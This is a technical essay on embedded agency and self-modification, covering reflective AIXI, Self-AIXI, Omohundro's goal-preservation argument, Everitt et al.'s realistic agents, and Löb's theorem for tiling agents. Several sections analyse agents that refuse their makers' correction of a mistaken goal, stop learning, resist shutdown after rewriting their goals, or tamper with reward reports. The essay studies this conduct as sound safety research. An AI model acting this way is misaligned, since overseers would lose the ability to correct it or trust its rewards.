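Joint AIXI's policy is outside its own class of hypotheses, and adding it to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group at Google that includes Hutter, explains why with an example. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent adds the second's actual policy to its list, its predictions change, and so does its own best policy. The second agent's list may now be missing the first agent's new policy. Correcting that list changes the second agent's policy, so the first agent's list may be incomplete again. A solution requires a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents defined over it.

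Researchers at MIRI found such a class using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle answers questions that no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Answering questions about machines that use an oracle normally requires a more powerful oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle. Each question is whether machine $M$, given input $h$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

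This seems to allow a paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. It would output 0 if the oracle answered yes and 1 if the oracle answered no, so either answer would be wrong.

The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. If $p$ is one half, the oracle flips a fair coin. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The same method works for other thresholds. If $p$ is 0.7, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.3, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once.

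Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines that can consult a reflective oracle. Its policy can be computed with the same oracle, so a world that contains reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, which restores realizability. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that the hypothesis class contains environments with other agents of equal power and, importantly for successors, any modification of the agent's optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can compute.

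This answers one of the replies to V_V, who had argued that AIXI can represent its own modification indirectly, as a handover to a subroutine. For reflective AIXI, the subroutine can be an exact copy of the agent or an equally powerful successor. But a hypothesis that includes the handover may start with too little weight to affect the agent's plans. Under hypotheses without the handover, reflective AIXI plans just as AIXI does.

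Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Their main reason is that one version of the oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate its answers ever more closely, but with no way to tell how close it has come. A randomised procedure can therefore approximate reflective AIXI, giving better answers the longer it runs. Nobody has shown this for the original AIXI. They also think reflective AIXI neatly resolves joint AIXI's problems with prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still classes reflective AIXI as "decoupled", the paper's word for Cartesian, because the agent's hypotheses describe environments and not the agent together with its environment.

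### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues changed the planning rule itself when they introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. This agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be running, updates the weights as it sees its own actions, and uses the mixture to predict what it will do later. Leaving out the discounting of future rewards, its rule is

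$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[r+V_\zeta(hae)\bigr]$$

where $V_\zeta$ is the expected reward if the agent goes on to behave as $\zeta$ predicts. In AIXI's rule, the term in this position assumes perfect choices from then on.

Self-AIXI can therefore give the right answer about the damaging pulse. If its policy mixture assigns 99% probability to replacing chip A after the pulse, it values the test at just over one half. It could likewise value the controller that counts finished boards at 15 working boards, because it counts the rewards it now receives, not what the new controller would aim at. Predicting one's own behaviour also seems closer to how people plan than assuming it will be optimal. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) remarks that we plan our future actions without knowing which strategy we will ultimately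 follow.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can come to plan more deeply as it learns. At first it improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Once the mixture $\zeta$ predicts this improved behaviour, the prediction already includes one step of planning, and improving on it gives two. Catt and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour would converge to AIXI's in this way.

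Catt and colleagues assumed, among other things, that the mixture gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's actual policy, but they didn't construct such a mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently show that reflective oracles provide one.

Another assumption is that the gap between the best reward the agent could get and the reward it expects from its own predicted behaviour does not become much larger after an unusual action than after a typical one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this assumption can fail for the simplicity-based priors this theory normally uses. For agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, there is a computable environment and a choice of programming language for measuring simplicity in which the agent never converges to the best policy, even though the truth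 is among its hypotheses. The choice of language matters because it can make a misleading hypothesis very short. In effect, the agent can expect to waste any opportunities an unfamiliar action would bring, so it avoids the action and never finds out that it was wrong.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds the original proof unjustified and proposes random exploration as a remedy. With probability $\tau$, the agent picks an action at random instead of the one it thinks best. The modified agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour, and this result does not require the disputed assumption.

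Random exploration is a poor remedy for an agent that can replace its own controller. Suppose one of the repair robot's ten actions installs the controller that miscounts boards, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The robot then has a 0.1% chance of installing it by accident at each step, and a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand steps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that exploration could incapacitate an agent without violating a guarantee of eventual optimality, because every policy counts as optimal once the agent can no longer affect the world.

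### One hypothesis for the agent and its surroundings

Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately. Its percepts change the weights of the environments but not the relative weights of the policies, and its actions do the reverse. If the robot watches pulses ruin three other controllers of the same make, it learns about controllers in its environment, but this doesn't make it more confident that it is running a policy that a pulse would change.

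The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have hypotheses that cover both. A "universe" in this framework is one program that generates the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI, and every action or percept changes the weights of whole universes. An agent can then learn about itself by watching others, and predict others from what it knows about itself. The paper measures how closely a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ are connected within a universe $\lambda$ by

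$$S=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight. If the two are independent, $S$ is zero. Suppose the robot's controller takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment consists of little more than a second copy. Describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing them together takes little more than 1,000, so $S$ is roughly 1,000 bits. The authors prove that under a simplicity prior there is no upper limit on $S$, whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity.

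This gives some support to matheist's suggestion that several AIXItl machines in one room could learn from each other's accidents, since a program that computes all the machines in the same way is short. But the theorem concerns prior weights, and its proof relies on specially constructed examples. It doesn't show that a robot would learn to avoid the pulse in time.

A universe can also end before the agent's next action. The probability of this is assigned to a special symbol, which means that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. This comes closer to the anvil problem than anything in AIXI's class, where a history can end only because the percepts stop. It works best with the paper's alternative to the reflective oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. When a computation never halts, a reflective oracle may distribute the missing probability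 arbitrarily among real outputs, whereas the new oracle leaves it unassigned. However, the new oracle requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many times they can consult it per action, which rules out perfect planning over an unlimited future.

Whether the agent uses any of this self-knowledge depends on how it plans. The paper's ideal agent plans over an infinite horizon and replaces its predictions of its own actions with whichever policy would be best. The paper acknowledges that this agent ignores its self-model when it makes decisions. It makes the same error about the pulse as joint AIXI. The paper's one-step planner does use its self-model, and would give the pulse roughly its true value.

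To fix the failure of fixed-horizon planners, they increase the number of steps $k$ over time. If $k$ grows without limit, they can prove that the agent's behaviour converges to what is optimal by its own beliefs. But a $k$-step planner assumes it will make the best choice at each of the next $k$ steps, and uses its self-model only after that. As $k$ grows, the planner therefore gives less and less weight to the possibility that something will change its controller in the near future. The standard of optimality it converges to ignores self-modification.

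Convergence guarantees accurate predictions only about the history that actually occurs, so the agent can still be wrong about actions it never takes. The paper proves that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy look best and that experience never contradicts. For example, a robot might believe that installing any new controller is a sign that it lives in a world with very low rewards. It would then refuse even the controller that repairs 60 boards, and so never collect the evidence that could change its mind.

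### An agent made of bits on the tape

All these agents still have a distinguished series of actions, even when they predict those actions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with what they called space-time embedded intelligence, proposing several degrees of embeddedness. In the most extreme, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment.

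A model that includes the agent can represent any change to the agent. The same rules govern the bits of the repair robot's controller and the bits of the circuit board, so a pulse, a visitor or the robot's own arm can overwrite either. The environment can therefore change the robot's policy. The robot can also affect the world without using a fixed output channel, since the heat of its processor affects the world in the same way as the movement of its arm.

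Wyeth and Hutter accept that treating the agent as any set of bits that the environment may alter seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their doubt seems reasonable, since we need AIXI's assumptions about actions and percepts to state its decision rule and prove that it learns. If the agent is only a set of bits, someone still has to explain what makes one set a better agent than another, and which later bits count as its successor.

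### Agents with no use for a faster processor

Recursive self-improvement, in which an agent uses each gain in capability to improve itself further, is difficult to describe in any model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and its main one. They say it isn't clear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement and leave the question for future research.

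The repair robot has reason to replace its controller, which is slow and misses good plans. Reflective AIXI, by contrast, already considers every plan and chooses the best one by its own beliefs, so replacing its policy can't increase its expected reward unless someone responds to the replacement, as Omega does in Botworld. The oracle-based agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are similarly idealised, although some plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

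An account of self-improvement would have to give the agent limited resources and a way to estimate the value of having more. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard treats this as a separate problem and proposes agents that model themselves, partly so that they can evaluate increases in their own computing resources.

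## When an agent keeps its goals through self-modification

AIXI can accept a harmful change to its own reasoning because it cannot directly represent the change. An agent that could represent it would have a simple reason to refuse. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that this reason applies to almost every sufficiently advanced AI system, whatever its goal. He thought such systems would protect their utility functions from modification unless their design explicitly counteracted the tendency.

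### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro points out that a change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterward. A more efficient algorithm benefits the agent forever, but a small accidental change to its goals also does harm forever. He imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal, which is worse than abandoning it.

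The argument needs four premises.

1. The agent's later actions depend on the goal it has at that time.
2. A successor with a different goal would serve the present goal worse than a successor that shares it.
3. The agent foresees which of its actions would change its goal, and how it would behave afterwards.
4. The agent judges these futures by its present utility function.

If all four premises hold, the agent rejects changes to its goal. Omohundro mentions premise 3 in passing, as the condition that the system can model the future effects of its actions at least to some extent. AIXI doesn't meet this condition for its own reasoning. Premise 4 is easier to overlook. Without it, an agent could judge each future by the goal it would have by then, and so adopt a goal that is trivial to achieve.

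Omohundro lists three exceptions to premise 2 in the talk. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored utility function equals zero. It might take up so much memory that deleting the unused parts is worthwhile. And an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and letting them see it, a case he credits to Carl Shulman. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds agents under pressure, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. Most of these agents still judge the change by their present goals, as premise 4 requires, and make it because a different goal serves the present ones better.

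There is still disagreement about how typical goal preservation is. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports the philosopher Gallow's critique of the wider claim that agents with almost any goal will seek the same things along the way. Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias agents towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, but not one towards survival. Omohundro's argument about goals therefore withstands this critique better than his parallel argument about self-protection.

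### A model of policy and utility modification

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They write each action as a pair, $a_t=(\breve a_t,\pi_{t+1})$, where $\breve a_t$ is a world action, which affects the environment, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the name of the agent's next policy. They use names, which could be the texts of programs, because no set of policies can contain every rule for choosing among its own members. When the agent modifies its utility function instead, the pair is $(\breve a_t,u_{t+1})$.

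The agent in the model can make any modification to itself at any step, which is a deliberate exaggeration. A proof that such an agent makes no harmful changes also applies to agents that can modify themselves less.

The model also assumes modification-independence. Two histories with the same world actions and percepts have the same utility and lead the agent to expect the same percepts next, even if the agent modified itself in only one of them. The utility function therefore neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, and nothing in the environment responds to it. This rules out all of Omohundro's exceptions, because in each the modification frees memory, influences someone else or counts directly towards utility.

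Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'=ha_te_t$ the history after the next action and percept. $Q(ha_t)$ is the expected value of taking action $a_t$, and $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of a history when policy $\pi$ chooses what to do next. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their value functions:

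$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha_t)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\bigr]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha_t)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h')\bigr]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{re}}(ha_t)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so it violates premise 4. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with $u_t$, the utility function they have now. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will choose all its later actions even if it modifies itself, so it violates premise 3. The realistic agent predicts its later actions using $\pi_{t+1}$, the policy that its current action installs.

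In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its present utility function returns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning the next game if it keeps this function. If it switches, every move is equally good under the new function, so it plays carelessly and is sure to lose. If we score only that game, the three agents compare the following values.

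| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps |

The rewrite is worth 0 by the original goal, whichever agent carries it out. The ignorant agent values it at 0.6 because it expects to keep playing as it does now.

### What the theorems establish

Always installing the constant function 1 is provably optimal for a hedonistic agent, because this policy scores 1 at every future step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can score more. This remains true if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, so foresight alone doesn't protect a goal.

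An agent that has rewritten itself in this way may do anything. In Everitt and colleagues' worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and it is hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't mind being switched off. They leave open which conditions lead to which result. They also distinguish hedonistic self-modification from wireheading, in which an agent leaves its goal alone and corrupts the evidence or reward it receives. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

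The proof for ignorant agents compares two policies that differ only in one modification. Both take the same world action, so the agent expects the same percepts from each. It also expects the same later actions, because it assumes that its present policy will choose them. It therefore calculates the same value for both policies. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent breaks the tie. If it chose at random among 1,000 such policies, including its own, it would replace its policy at the first step with a probability of 99.9%.

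The main theorem concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function. The agent may change its policy many times, but after any series of percepts, the action its current policy chooses has exactly the same value, by the initial utility function, as the action its initial policy would have chosen.

To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse than the initial one after some percept $e'$. The agent could instead take the same world action and install the initial policy, which would leave the probabilities of the possible percepts unchanged. The new policy would do no better than the initial one after any of these percepts, and it would do worse after $e'$. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, the new policy has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent doesn't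 install it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function measures expected utility by the initial goal. The theorem extends this result to policies that the initial policy no longer controls, but only in situations that the agent's own behaviour can lead to. An agent would lose nothing by installing a successor that has no sensible reply to an opening it never plays. If a fault then made the successor play that opening, the theorem would not guarantee good play.

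The ignorant agent's failure also shows why Omohundro's argument needs premise 3, and the hedonistic agent's failure shows why it needs premise 4. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers needn't forbid self-modification or penalize it in the utility function, which would also discourage useful changes such as faster code. Omohundro thinks prohibitions would fail anyway. If self-modification served its goals, a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and a system designed to find changes to itself repulsive might build another agent to do the forbidden calculations.

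### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that such an agent always keeps its policy under three assumptions. He had designed agents whose utility functions gave them no reason to manipulate their own observations, and he wanted to know whether they might rewrite those functions and then manipulate their observations anyway. His policies also return both an action and the next policy to use. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent adopts a new policy only if it is a strict improvement.

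He proves this by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better after a given history, it would also be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could come next. At that point, the other policy would have to choose a better pair of action and next policy than the present policy does. But the present policy chooses the best pair by definition.

Hibbard defends the rule about strict improvements by asking why an agent would bother with a change that gains it nothing. But the rule hides whether the agent understands the danger of modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. Such an agent never sees a strict improvement in a modification alone, so under this rule it leaves itself unmodified without understanding the danger. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that every optimal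 policy of a realistic agent is safe. This is more useful for ruling out accidents than Hibbard's result, which shows only that a safe optimal policy exists.

Hibbard also assumes that an optimal policy exists, which isn't obvious when there are infinitely many possible modifications. Everitt and colleagues prove that one does by matching each self-modifying policy with an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions in the same situations. The two policies have equal value, and there is already a proof that an optimal ordinary policy exists.

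### The ignorant agent and AIXI

The ignorant value function contains the Cartesian error in its simplest form. AIXI's rule assumes that the same maximiser will choose every later action, and the ignorant value function assumes that the same policy $\pi$ will. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

But AIXI usually isn't indifferent to self-modification, because it has no channel for modifying itself separate from its actions in the world. The repair robot turned down a new controller because it would lose an hour, and accepted when a visitor paid for that hour. The theorem about ignorant agents covers only choices between modifications that accompany the same world action, so it sets aside such gains and losses.

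AIXI can also represent a modification indirectly, as handing control to a subroutine. The ignorant agent is more thoroughly Cartesian in this respect. It can't do anything similar, because modification-independence means that what it expects to see can't depend on how it has modified itself.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification could still plan with the ignorant value function. Joint AIXI comes close to this, since it predicts the damage from the test pulse but plans as if it will still make the best choice afterwards. Self-AIXI, which plans using predictions of its own behaviour, is closer to the realistic agent. However, it has to learn from experience which policy each action installs, while the realistic agent knows this by assumption.

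### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The realistic agent must predict what its successor would do in every situation the successor could reach. No real agent can do this for a successor more intelligent than itself, and it will make mistakes even with simpler successors.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this hope can fail. They study an $\epsilon$-optimiser, an agent whose choice has an expected value within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. If it is an $\epsilon$-optimiser at the start, the expected loss from having replaced its initial policy by step $t$ is at most

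$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. This must not exceed $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other term is the largest possible loss, the whole value of the future. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit on $\delta$ is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it reaches this maximum of 10.

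In a simple construction, an agent can come close to this limit. The agent installs a new policy at every step. These policies take the action worth 1 until a certain step, and the action worth 0 forever after. With the same numbers, the agent behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then achieves nothing. From the first step, this looks almost optimal, because the discounted value of everything after step 66 is less than 0.01.

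The limit also applies only on average over what the agent might observe. An $\epsilon$-optimiser can therefore install a successor that fails completely after a percept, if that percept is improbable enough.

The result depends partly on where the error bound applies. A fixed policy could also earn 1 for 66 steps and nothing afterwards, and it would still be within 0.01 of optimal at the start. An agent without self-modification does better only if its errors also stay within $\epsilon$ at every later history, which is natural to expect if it keeps using the same decision procedure. The danger of self-modification is that the agent can hand over to a successor with a worse procedure, and a bound at the start does little to prevent a handover far in the future.

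How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its makers also care less about later steps, the loss is small by their standards too. Tětek and colleagues think designers would more likely introduce discounting because long-term plans are too hard to compute without it, in which case the deterioration is serious. They stress that this is a worst case and that an actual agent could do much better.

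Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent installs only policies that are optimal by its own, almost correct, standards, so self-modification doesn't add to the original error.

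With $\epsilon=0$, their theorem reduces to the result about realistic agents, except that they prove it "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They say there are counterexamples to the original claim that the result always holds. But a counterexample would need a series of percepts with probability zero, and both papers assume that every percept has positive probability. Under that assumption, the two statements seem equivalent for any finite series.

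### Modifications with unknown effects

In both papers, the agent knows exactly which policy each of its actions installs. But a robot that alters itself with a soldering iron, or a program that edits its own source code, can be wrong about what the change will do. Everitt and colleagues say this is the assumption that most needs relaxing. The result about imperfect knowledge doesn't relax it, because that result is about errors in the agent's beliefs about the environment, the goal or the discount factor.

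An agent in this position may rationally risk its goal. Suppose the chess agent finds an edit that would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the edit will also corrupt its goal, after which it would never win. With the edit, its overall chance of winning is $0.95\cdot0.7=0.665$. This is still higher than 0.6, so a realistic agent, which judges the future by its present goal, accepts the edit.

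The agent may also overlook some of the harm that modifying itself would do. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes edits that improve current performance but erode the conditions for learning, so that a limited amount of corrective feedback no longer generalises. An agent that doesn't foresee this will consider only the performance gain when it evaluates such an edit.

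The theorem also assumes modification-independence, which means that an agent's observations don't depend on how it modifies itself. Soares's Precommitment game violates this assumption, because Omega hands over its cargo only if Rob's registers contain a certain program. A realistic agent in Rob's place would have good reason to rewrite itself, and the theorem doesn't apply. Hibbard excludes the same case by assuming that the environment can't read the agent's program. These agents are therefore still largely Cartesian. They have a special kind of action that changes their policy, but their reasoning has no other physical connection to the world.

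Tětek and colleagues accept this as a way to study one aspect of embedded agency before a full theory exists. They add that it isn't clear what would count as self-modification for a truly embedded agent, because no sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment.

### Preserving a mistaken goal

The case for goal preservation so far assumes that the original goal was right. Suppose the repair robot's makers wanted working boards but mistakenly gave it the goal of finished boards. It finishes 100 boards a week, of which 15 work. The makers offer to install a controller that would repair 40 boards a week properly. A realistic robot evaluates this change with the same calculation that would protect a good goal from corruption. By its present goal, the change would cut its weekly score from 100 to 40, so it refuses the correction.

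Everitt and colleagues list this first among the remaining problems of realistic agents. They add that if a designer lets the utility function change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to make itself stop learning, because its later goals would conflict with its present one. A designer can avoid this by writing a single utility function that depends on the evidence in the history, so the agent can learn without changing its utility function. A realistic agent may also remove the part of itself that explores, since exploratory actions usually lower its expected utility.

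Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their objective as settled and expect that human intervention will not correct the objective or their errors in pursuing it. He accepts that an agent uncertain about its objective does better to defer to humans, under further conditions on its probabilities and on how rational the humans are. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists playing checkers because it would then play less chess, has no such uncertainty.

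A different approach changes what the goal rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that accept updates. It also defines the opposite danger, that a goal might encourage an agent to seek a change. The test for this caps the value of ending up with a different goal at the value of keeping the present one. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. Omohundro's impoverished system fails this test. Suppose that, judged by its present goal, it expects 0.6 if it keeps that goal and 0.8 if it takes the marketer's money and changes. The cap reduces the value of changing to 0.6, so the agent no longer prefers to change.

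The same paper calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Without the second condition, a robot could accept every correction to its own controller and still build another robot that accepts none.

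## Why proof does not give trust in an equally strong successor

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has to foresee everything its successor would do, but no agent can do this for a better planner than itself. If the repair robot could foresee every repair a better controller would choose, it would already know how to make those repairs, and the new controller would save time but contribute no new ideas. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, credit this observation to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle in 2013 after the writer Vernor Vinge. The predecessor must base its trust on general reasoning, called Vingean reflection, that is consistent with this principle.

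Backwards induction, a standard way to plan around other agents' choices, violates the principle. The planner works out what the agent facing the last decision would do, then moves back to the decision before it. To plan for a successor this way, the predecessor would have to make all the successor's decisions itself.

### General facts about a successor

Chess programmers have long managed without such predictions. The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did. According to *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, they looked at how it searched through possible games, which gave them a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

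In the theory of tiling agents, the same idea becomes a rule that the predecessor may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical expressions for "every" and "some". The repair robot may try to prove that every board its successor releases will work, but the proof must not depend on knowing that the successor will release board 17 on Tuesday. The robot could start by reading the few lines of the successor's program that switch on the arm, since these determine what must happen before any board leaves the bench.

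The difficulty of verifying a successor depends on how much freedom it has. Soares and Fallenstein think existing verification methods could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They consider verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war to be a different problem, because the general has far more room for clever and unexpected strategies.

### The assumption of logical omniscience

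Standard Bayesian decision theory can't express the predecessor's uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein explain why with a black box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a very complicated device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A Bayesian reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it also knows which chute the ball will come out of. This is because the theory assumes that the reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis it considers. A real reasoner could have the complete blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

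A successor's program is a machine of this kind. Let $c$ be its code and $x$ everything it will observe before it acts. For a logically omniscient predecessor,

$$P(\text{successor does } b \mid c, x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c(x)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The predecessor can still be unsure about $x$, such as which boards will arrive next week, but it knows what the code will do with any given boards. Suppose the new controller compares a billion repair plans before it picks one. The predecessor in this model knows which plan the controller will pick as soon as it has read the code, so the successor can't discover anything the predecessor doesn't already know. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, likewise criticises expected utility maximisation in general for failing to reflect the Vingean principle.

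An agent can have probabilities and utilities without being logically omniscient. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) models agents who do not know all the logical or mathematical implications of what they know, and shows that under very weak conditions an expected utility formula can still represent their preferences. The states in the formula are subjective, so they can include possibilities that a perfect logician would rule out. The model can therefore describe a predecessor that is unsure what a known program will do, but it leaves open which general facts about the program should make the predecessor trust it.

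### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this question with agents that use formal proofs. A proof can establish something about every action a successor might take without listing the actions, so it fits the Vingean principle. Engineers also use proofs when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but in 2015 they considered proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein reply to the objection that any difficulties might be artefacts of logic by saying that many of them carried over into early probabilistic logics. But Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the particular obstacle described below does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

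A tiling agent in this sense has a goal $G$, which is either achieved or not, and a formal theory $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action $b$ only after it has found a proof in $T$ that the action achieves the goal:

$$T\vdash b\to G$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also accept an action if the agent can prove that it will have no important effects, which lets a successor safely do nothing.

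Let $G$ be the condition that no faulty board leaves the workshop. The repair robot tries to release as many boards as possible, but none of its actions may violate $G$. Assume that a board's circuit diagram and test readings are enough to calculate whether it works, so this is a mathematical question. To prove that releasing board 17 achieves $G$, the robot then has to prove that board 17 works.

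The robot now considers a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule, but has a faster processor and better methods for finding proofs. Building the successor is an action, so the robot must first prove in $T$ that the successor will never release a faulty board. One would expect this to be easy, because the successor releases only boards that it has proved to work, by the same standard of proof the robot relies on.

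### Löb's theorem

This reasoning assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true, a property that logicians call soundness. The robot would need to prove something about soundness inside $T$. That is possible to state, because a proof in $T$ is a finite list of sentences that a program can check, and one can encode such lists as numbers. A theory that can do arithmetic can therefore express facts about its own proofs. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Write $\Box p$ for the sentence "there is a proof of $p$ in $T$". The soundness of $T$ with respect to $p$ is then

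$$\Box p\to p$$

or "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true".

The logician Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that state their own provability, and Martin Hugo Löb's answer led to a general limit on statements of this kind. If $T$ proves $\Box p\to p$, then $T$ already proves $p$. The theorem also holds inside the theory:

$$\Box(\Box p\to p)\to\Box p$$

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls $\Box p\to p$ a statement of self-trust and illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Even someone with no idea whether the hypothesis is true would like to say that if it is provable, it is true. But if $T$ could prove this modest claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis itself, and $T$ would be unsound if the hypothesis is false.

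Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that are enough to derive the theorem.

- For any $p$, there is a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $p$".
- Whenever $T$ proves $q$, it also proves $\Box q$.
- $T$ proves that if $q\to r$ and $q$ are both provable, then so is $r$.
- $T$ proves that if $q$ is provable, then $\Box q$ is provable too.

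Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box p\to p$. It then proves each of the following lines.

1. $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to p)$, by the choice of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to p)$, since a proof of $\psi$ gives a proof of anything $T$ proves equivalent to it.
3. $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box p)$, by applying the third condition to line 2.
4. $\Box\psi\to\Box\Box\psi$, by the fourth condition.
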